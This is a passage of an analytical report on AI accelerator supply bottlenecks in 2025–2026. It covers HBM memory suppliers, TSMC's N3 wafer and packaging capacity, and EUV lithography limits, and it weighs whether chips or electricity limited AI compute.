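| HBM4 status | Close to two-thirds of the supply for Nvidia's Vera Rubin | Shipping to its largest customer since February 2026 | In volume production for Vera Rubin |
| Output already sold | Orders full to the end of 2027 | 2026 HBM | 2026 HBM4, and reportedly 75% of its 2027 supply |

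Samsung took a risk by making HBM4 with its newest DRAM process, known as 1c, while its competitors began with the 1b process they already knew from HBM3E. A newer process fits more data into the same area and uses less power, but early yields are usually worse. Samsung also makes the base die in its own 4 nm foundry. According to 박, the memory runs reliably at 11.7 gigabits a second per connection.

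SK hynix's position with Nvidia is stronger than its overall share suggests. The two-thirds figure in Borecraft's *The HBM4E sampling race obscures who actually holds Rubin* is for Vera Rubin, the Nvidia platform that follows Blackwell, whereas Counterpoint's shares cover all customers and generations. Wang (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron face HBM4 race*, expected the market to switch to HBM4 only in the second half of the year. So Samsung's second-quarter gain doesn't show that it has taken a similar amount of Nvidia's HBM4 business.

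Micron entered this market later. TechInsights took apart an Nvidia B300 accelerator and found Micron's 12-layer HBM3E (*High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300*), which is direct evidence that Micron has passed Nvidia's qualification tests. Vaidyanathan told Cutress that Micron's HBM4 was also in volume production.

Buyers have had to order ever further ahead. By May 2024, SK hynix had sold all of its HBM for 2024 and almost all for 2025, according to Fortune (2024). Burch writes that by February 2026 its order book was full through the fourth quarter of 2027. The figure for Micron's 2027 supply comes from *The AI Shortage That Could Become a Glut*, an article by The Culled Criterion, an AI-assisted newsroom, and is less certain than the rest.

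The ranking of the three suppliers could change again. Lillian Chen (2026), in *Samsung could become HBM market share leader in 2027*, reported that market watchers expect Samsung to make more 1c DRAM and raise its HBM4 prices. Samsung also sent customers the first HBM4E samples in May 2026, but the Nvidia product that will use HBM4E isn't due in volume until late 2027.

### Possible new suppliers

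CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, has about 10% of the world DRAM market and ranks fourth in HBM, according to *AI: China’s CXMT’s #4 HBM rank* (Parekh, 2026). Tom's Hardware reports that it is testing HBM3E samples with two Chinese AI chip designers, Alibaba's T-Head and Cambricon. CXMT is therefore about one generation behind the three main suppliers, and testing samples is an early step toward volume production.

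In January 2026 the US Commerce Department limited sales of the H200 to Chinese companies, partly because of the memory shortage, according to Burch. A member of Congress had argued that HBM3E in chips bound for China could otherwise go to American customers.

In November 2026, TSMC was reported to be considering making its own memory. Even if it goes ahead, it would need time to develop a DRAM process and equip a factory, so it could do little to ease the current shortage.

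### Why new supply takes years

A memory factory takes at least two years to build and equip, according to CIGI's *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone*. SK hynix is due to open a cleanroom, the filtered hall that houses the machines, at Yongin in South Korea in February 2027. IntuitionLabs lists later SK hynix sites for 2028 and 2029. Micron's first new factory in Idaho should start its first wafers around mid-2027. After a site opens, the company still has to install machines, raise yields and get customers' approval. CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch* forecasts no relief from SK hynix's new plants before late 2027.

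Tom's Hardware reports that SK hynix has also started work on an HBM assembly plant. Such a plant increases the number of dies the company can stack but not the number it can make.

Forecasts of when the shortage will end vary by several years. SK hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, said in July 2026 that 2027 would be the worst year and that the shortage would last until at least 2030 (Roach, 2026, *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*). In September, Intel's Tan also warned that 2027 could be worse than 2026 (Fan, 2026, *Intel CEO warns of 2027 memory crunch and tighter CPU supply*). But in late November, TrendForce predicted that prices would stabilise in 2027 and fall in 2028 (Morales, 2026, *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim*). In *Memory Solutions for Gen AI Part 27*, Counterpoint's Hwang (2026) had also picked 2028 as the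 likely turning point.

Kwak was speaking on the day SK hynix listed its shares on Nasdaq, and a memory maker benefits when customers are worried enough to sign long contracts. Tan is a better witness on this point because Intel has to work around the shortage. TrendForce's forecast also fits the factory dates better than Kwak's, because several large plants should be producing by 2028. But TrendForce is forecasting prices, which can stop rising while many customers still can't get all the memory they want.

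### Are the makers holding back?

Memory makers have good reason to fear building too much. In 2023 the industry was in its worst slump ever. Samsung cut production by half, and SK hynix and Micron were selling memory for less than it cost to make, according to Morehead.

IDC (2026), a market research firm, says that AI demand is the main cause of the shortage but that "deliberate supply discipline" has made it worse, with producers putting profit ahead of volume. CIGI describes the industry as wary of another collapse. CSIS notes that suppliers and their shareholders benefit from the shortage and that the three companies' public positions look uniform. Micron's 87% margin fits the idea that producers are holding back supply, since a margin that high would normally make every producer hurry to expand.

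None of this is evidence of an agreement between the companies. With only three large producers, each can see that extra output would lower the price of everything it sells, so all three might limit production without consulting one another.

There is also strong evidence of a physical shortage. Stocks fell to three weeks of supply in late 2025, so makers weren't holding large amounts of finished memory. Customers were getting only half to two-thirds of what they wanted in the medium term, according to Creative Strategies' *The Next Debate in Memory Is Duration, Not Demand*. Makers also used to get more bits from the same factory by shrinking the memory cells, but SemiAnalysis says this progress has slowed sharply, which leaves supply more dependent on new capacity. Samsung's gain of 12 percentage points in one quarter suggests the three suppliers are competing hard for HBM, although a company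 can fight for a larger share and still be cautious about its total number of wafers.

The timing suggests that both explanations are partly right. To add supply in 2026, a factory had to be under way by 2024, when makers had barely recovered from their losses. Caution after the slump probably explains some of the missing capacity, but that doesn't mean makers could produce much more now if they chose to. The case for deliberate restraint will be much stronger if the new cleanrooms are ready in 2027 and 2028 and their owners are slow to fill them with machines while margins remain this high.

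Burch instead blames a buyer, OpenAI. In October 2025 OpenAI was reported to be seeking 900,000 DRAM wafers a month from Samsung and SK hynix, or 10.8 million a year. Burch estimates that a 10-gigawatt data-centre project would need about 3 million in total, and suggests that OpenAI may be buying the rest to stop people from running AI on their own devices. But the 900,000 figure was a target for 2029, and the two companies' combined capacity in February 2026 was only about 1.3 million wafers a month, so OpenAI can't have been taking close to 900,000 a month when prices rose in 2025. The motive is also speculation, since OpenAI could want the memory for later projects.

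The evidence for ordinary hoarding is stronger. CIGI cites reports of it among street traders and large manufacturers in China, Japan and California. Orders placed out of fear of shortages make demand look larger than it is, and buyers may cancel them once supply improves. If they cancel as the new factories open, the industry could return to a glut. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) also raises this risk.

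## Leading-edge wafers and how the shortages combine

In March 2025, shortly before Nvidia's GTC conference, Cutress was the guest on the hundredth episode of the HPCpodcast. The episode notes, insideHPC's *Dr. Ian Cutress on the State of Advanced Chips*, list global chip manufacturing and the GPU market among the subjects but don't include his answers. A year later, he discussed demand in *An Interview with Pat Gelsinger (2026)*. Gelsinger, who ran Intel until 2024 and now invests in start-ups, told him that the industry had never before seen such demand for processors and DRAM at the same time. Cutress replied that investors often ask him when the demand will end and that he struggles to predict it. The only ending he could foresee was a market collapse.

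So Cutress expects the boom to last as long as buyers find AI worth paying for. He also argued that the value of the tokens a chip produces matters more than their number, and that code was the most valuable kind. In that exchange he gave no growth rate for AI compute and did not rank wafers, packaging and memory. He had firmer views on wafer manufacturing, where he doubts that a shortcut is coming.

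### Why TSMC can't add wafers quickly

A new leading-edge factory costs roughly $30 billion, according to Creative Strategies' *The Reordering To AI/HPC*. TSMC must finish the building before it can install any machines. According to a SemiWiki forum summary of TSMC's July 2025 earnings call, construction was the limit on how fast 2 nm (N2) production could grow.

Spending decisions therefore take years to produce wafers. SemiAnalysis points out that TSMC's capital spending passed its previous peak only in 2025, although the AI boom began in late 2022. In July 2026 TSMC raised its 2026 capital budget to between $60 billion and $64 billion (S&P Global, 2026). The company is also building more 3 nm (N3) factories, which is unusual for a node already past its planned growth. But the Arizona factory won't reach volume production until the second half of 2027, and the Japanese factory not until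 2028, according to *TSMC Earnings, New N3 Fabs, The Nvidia Ramp* (2026).

The finest layers of a chip need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Cutress has put their price at $150 million each and their speed at 150 wafers an hour, one layer at a time. A machine running nonstop for 30 days could expose 108,000 layers. If each wafer needed 20 EUV layers, an illustrative figure, that would be enough for 5,400 wafers. An extra 50,000 wafers a month would then take at least ten machines.

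Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, thinks these machines could become the ultimate limit on AI compute after 2028, because ASML makes fewer than 100 a year (Longport). ASML plans to raise its capacity by 30% in 2027 and another 30% in 2028, or 69% over the two years. If it carries out this expansion, that would delay the limit Patel expects. Morningstar reports that TSMC sees no material bottleneck to its own expansion.

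Gelsinger, who backs the light-source start-up xLight, expects factories to use wavelengths shorter than EUV's 13.5 nm within ten years. Cutress said he didn't expect to see that in his lifetime, and bet him a dollar. Cutress had recently worked through the numbers for a start-up that promised X-ray lithography. He calculated that a synchrotron, a large ring-shaped particle accelerator, could process at most 40 wafers a day across all its beams, while an EUV machine processes 90 times as many.

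He also reminded Gelsinger of the 450 mm wafer, which has 2.25 times the area of today's wafers. Cutress said that Intel, IBM and others had solved the technical problems, but the industry dropped the idea because the change would cost a trillion dollars. Cutress's scepticism deserves more weight because he was arguing from physics and cost, while Gelsinger has money in xLight. Neither idea could add wafers this decade.

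A factory with all its machines still has to learn to use them. Defects are common when a node is new, and engineers reduce them over months by tracing each cause. The formula for random defects gives these yields for a phone-sized die of 1 square centimetre and an accelerator die of 8:

| Defects per square centimetre | Perfect dies, 1 cm² | Perfect dies, 8 cm² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 82% | 20% |
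| 0.1 | 90% | 45% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 67% |

Halving the defect density from 0.2 to 0.1 more than doubles the number of defect-free accelerator dies from the same number of wafers, but adds only a tenth to the supply of phone chips. Phone makers usually move to a new node first, partly because they can tolerate early defect rates that would leave a maker of large dies with too few working chips.

### Accelerators move to N3

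When Cutress interviewed Kevin Zhang in 2024, he asked whether TSMC's research was shifting toward AI customers, who "want it all tomorrow". Zhang agreed that AI was becoming a major user of the most advanced silicon, but said mobile was still a large-volume business that also needed the newest technology (*TSMC Technology Interview*). At the time, Apple, Qualcomm and MediaTek used N3 for phones and Intel used it for PCs, while nearly all AI accelerators were still on the 5 nm family.

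That separation ended in 2026. Nvidia's Rubin, Google's TPUs from the seventh generation and Amazon's Trainium3 all use N3, as do many of the CPUs and network chips installed alongside them. SemiAnalysis estimated in March that AI would take just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. It expected TSMC to run N3 above its nominal capacity in the second half of 2026, partly by moving some process steps to other factories.

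TSMC has added N3 capacity faster than some analysts expected. JPMorgan forecast at most 145,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to Fudzilla. Capacity had already reached 160,000 to 175,000 by the second quarter, according to supply-chain sources in TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight* (2026). The sources said that supply was still short and that TSMC was planning price rises of up to 15%. Natarajan Ramachandran, a Broadcom executive, told Reuters that he would once have called TSMC's capacity effectively "unlimited" but that it was now constraining the supply chain (TrendForce). In June, Wei told shareholders that TSMC would not be able to meet demand for a long time, according to Cabili's *TSMC chief says AI chip demand will outpace supply for years* (2026).

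TSMC decides who gets the wafers, and it has favoured AI chips. Accelerators bring in more money because they have larger dies and more complex packaging, and their buyers commit years ahead. Phone makers can keep old products on sale for longer or move to N2.

The memory shortage may also free some N3 wafers, because more expensive memory raises phone prices and reduces sales. SemiAnalysis calculated that giving accelerators a quarter of the 437,000 N3 wafers meant for phones in 2026 would allow about 700,000 more Rubin GPUs. That is only six or seven GPUs per wafer, which seems low because a wafer has room for about 65 dies of the largest size and each GPU needs two. Even if half the dies were faulty, there would be enough for 16 GPUs. The CPUs and network chips that go with each GPU may explain part of the gap. The extra GPUs would also need HBM, which is scarce because of the same memory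 shortage.

### The smallest input sets output

Suppose L is the number of good processor dies available and each accelerator needs a of them. H is the number of HBM stacks and each accelerator needs h. P is the number of packages the lines can assemble. Ignoring packaging failures, the number of finished accelerators is

N = min(L/a, P, H/h)

If there is enough logic for 10 million accelerators, packaging for 6 million and HBM for 7 million, output is 6 million. Increasing packaging capacity by half, to 9 million, raises output by only 17%, to 7 million, because HBM then becomes the limit.

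Real output can be lower than this formula gives, because companies buy their inputs separately. Suppose two designers share the same 6 million packaging slots and 7 million sets of HBM. The first has packaging for 4 million chips and HBM for 3 million, while the second has packaging for 2 million and HBM for 4 million. Together they can make only 5 million chips, because the first is short of memory and the second is short of packaging. Such differences between companies are probably partly why accounts of the shortage disagree. The uneven split also fits Google's case in late 2025, when it cut its TPU target over packaging while Nvidia held most of the CoWoS-L lines.

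The three inputs also affect one another. According to SemiAnalysis, TSMC plans its CoWoS capacity around the N3 wafers it expects to have, since extra packaging lines would sit idle. The supplies therefore tend to stay fairly closely matched, and a modest shift in one can change which input limits production.

### Packaging and memory in 2025, wafers in 2026

The research group Epoch AI provides the best public test of the model for 2025. It estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and, by value, over 90% of its HBM, but only about 12% of advanced logic dies. Epoch concludes that packaging and memory were the main bottlenecks that year.

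To get these shares, Epoch estimated how many chips each company sold and multiplied by what one chip needs. For Nvidia and AMD it added the parts and unfinished chips in their inventories. It then divided by the total supply of each input:

- For logic, it divided TSMC's revenue from 3 to 5 nm nodes by estimated wafer prices and scaled up for TSMC's 90% market share, which gave 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers.
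- For CoWoS, it drew a straight line between published year-end capacity estimates and arrived at 580,000 to 625,000 wafers.
- For HBM, it used Micron's estimates of the market's size, which gave about $31.6 billion.

TSMC makes a processor die about 16 weeks before the accelerator ships and packages it about eight weeks before, so Epoch counted logic supply from roughly September 2024 to August 2025. It ran the calculation many times, drawing the uncertain values at random from plausible ranges each time, and reported the median.

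Nearly all these inputs are estimates, including yields, prices and the number of chips sold. Epoch also left out Google's and Amazon's inventories, which probably makes its totals slightly low. Still, the results are consistent with one another. Twelve per cent of the logic supply is about 400,000 wafers, or 26 million possible dies of the largest size. Ninety per cent of the CoWoS supply is about 540,000 wafers, or roughly 9 million packages at 16 per wafer. That is about three possible dies per package. If two-thirds of them work, there are two good dies per package, which is the number in each of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. The gap between 12% and 90% is also far too wide to be explained by errors in these estimates.

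The conclusion Epoch draws from the gap is less secure. The four designers used 12% of the wafers, but the other 88% were not necessarily free. TSMC described N3 and N5 as tight in July 2025, and the threefold shortfall that Wei described that autumn included advanced wafers, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC says advanced node capacity falls short of AI demand*. The shares do show where more supply could have come from. To double their logic wafers, the four designers would have had to take about one in seven of those that other customers were using, and AI companies could outbid phone makers for them. The designers couldn't have doubled their packaging or HBM that way, because other customers had less than a tenth of the supply of each.

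SemiAnalysis's claim that N3 wafers had become one of the biggest constraints, if not the biggest, covers a different year and a smaller pool of wafers than Epoch's count. Epoch included all 3 to 5 nm production, and most accelerators in 2025 used the older processes in that range. In 2026 they moved to N3 together. The older capacity is little help because a Rubin die can't simply be made on a 5 nm line. Once AI chips use 60% of N3 wafers, there are also far fewer left to take from other customers. Raising that share to 86% would provide 43% more wafers for AI even if TSMC added no capacity, but only 14% of N3 would then be left to take.

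Some analysts see memory as a tighter limit than wafers for 2026. TechInsights' podcast *The Chip Observer* describes advanced logic as tight but memory, especially HBM, as tighter. Stacy Rasgon of the investment firm Bernstein also considers memory the tightest part of the chain, in Tom's Hardware's *A deeper look at the tightened chipmaking supply chain*. SemiAnalysis holds a similar view, since it expects accelerator makers to run short of HBM as soon as they get more wafers. There is more agreement that packaging has eased. Cortex Advisory's *The real bottleneck in AI chips isn't capacity* cites a TrendForce report that the gap between CoWoS supply and demand would narrow from about 20% to 10% by the end of 2026. On this evidence, wafers and HBM were probably both close to limiting production for most of 2026, with the tighter of the two depending on the company and the month.

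### From accelerators to compute

The model gives the number of accelerators, but AI developers care about how much computing they do, and the two can move in opposite directions. In the example with packaging for 9 million accelerators and HBM for 7 million, suppose a new generation does twice the work per package but needs 50% more HBM, the increase SemiAnalysis gives for the step from Blackwell to Rubin. The memory would then be enough for only 4.7 million packages. Compared with the original 6 million, the number of accelerators would fall by 22%, while total compute would rise by 56%.

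Part of this gain comes from putting more silicon and memory into each package, which uses up the scarce inputs faster. The rest comes from getting more out of each wafer, but new nodes help less with this than they used to. In *TSMC SVP Kevin Zhang opens up on process technology development*, Shilov said in a question to Zhang that transistor density rises about 30% from N5 to N3, 15% from N3 to N2, and 7% to 10% for A16, the next node. Zhang answered that power efficiency was still improving at a steady rate.

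Cutress heard a less positive account from AMD, a TSMC customer. In *Mark Papermaster, AMD CTO / Ian Interviews #47* (2026), he asked whether single-core performance was approaching a limit. Papermaster was optimistic about AMD's designs but conceded that "we're getting less on every technology node". He said that energy efficiency was no longer improving as it once had, though density still was. AMD was the first TSMC customer to submit a finished N2 design, so he is well placed to judge. As nodes contribute less, designers have to rely more on better architecture and lower-precision arithmetic, or buy more wafers.

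New accelerators also add to the old ones rather than replacing them. OpenAI's finance chief said in November 2025 that the company still used Nvidia's Ampere chips, released in 2020, to run its models. A cap on yearly production therefore limits how fast the total grows, but the total keeps rising even when production is flat. Models also improve through better algorithms. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities, although compute is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

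### Nvidia's growth and the supply of power

Nvidia's rapid growth is consistent with a serious shortage. Its quarterly revenue doubled in a year to $115.8 billion, as Xinhua reported in *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (November 2026). TSMC has nearly doubled its CoWoS capacity each year, so a company limited by packaging could grow at about this rate. Revenue also rises when each package costs more, and Nvidia's packages have become larger and more expensive.

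Growth alone doesn't show whether there is a shortage, because a shortage consists of the orders that suppliers can't fill. SemiAnalysis reported in March 2026 that it had asked every specialist AI cloud company it knew for a small cluster and found none available. The price of renting Nvidia's Hopper GPUs was rising even though they were almost two generations old. Without the shortages, Nvidia would probably have grown even faster.

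A more serious objection is that the amount of compute in use also depends on a fourth input, electricity. Accelerators can't run until they are in a data centre with enough power. Ben Bajarin of Creative Strategies told Tom's Hardware that even if the industry made all the GPUs customers want, "we can't really house them because we don't have the gigawatts".

Wei gave the opposite account in January 2026. In remarks quoted in Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, he said that cloud companies had started work on their power supply five or six years earlier and had told him that TSMC's silicon was the bottleneck. Wei sells silicon, and he was relaying claims from customers who wanted more of it. Patel also thinks power is the easier problem, because data centres can generate their own with fuel cells or converted aircraft engines.

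Input prices are better evidence than high GPU rental prices for deciding between Bajarin and Wei, since working GPUs would be scarce whichever of them is right. If most buyers had nowhere to plug in more accelerators, they would have little reason to pay up to 15% more for N3 wafers, or several times the contract price for HBM. Some buyers may be stockpiling, and power is surely the first limit in places where the grid is full. But judging by these prices, the industry as a whole seems to have run out of chips before electricity in 2026.
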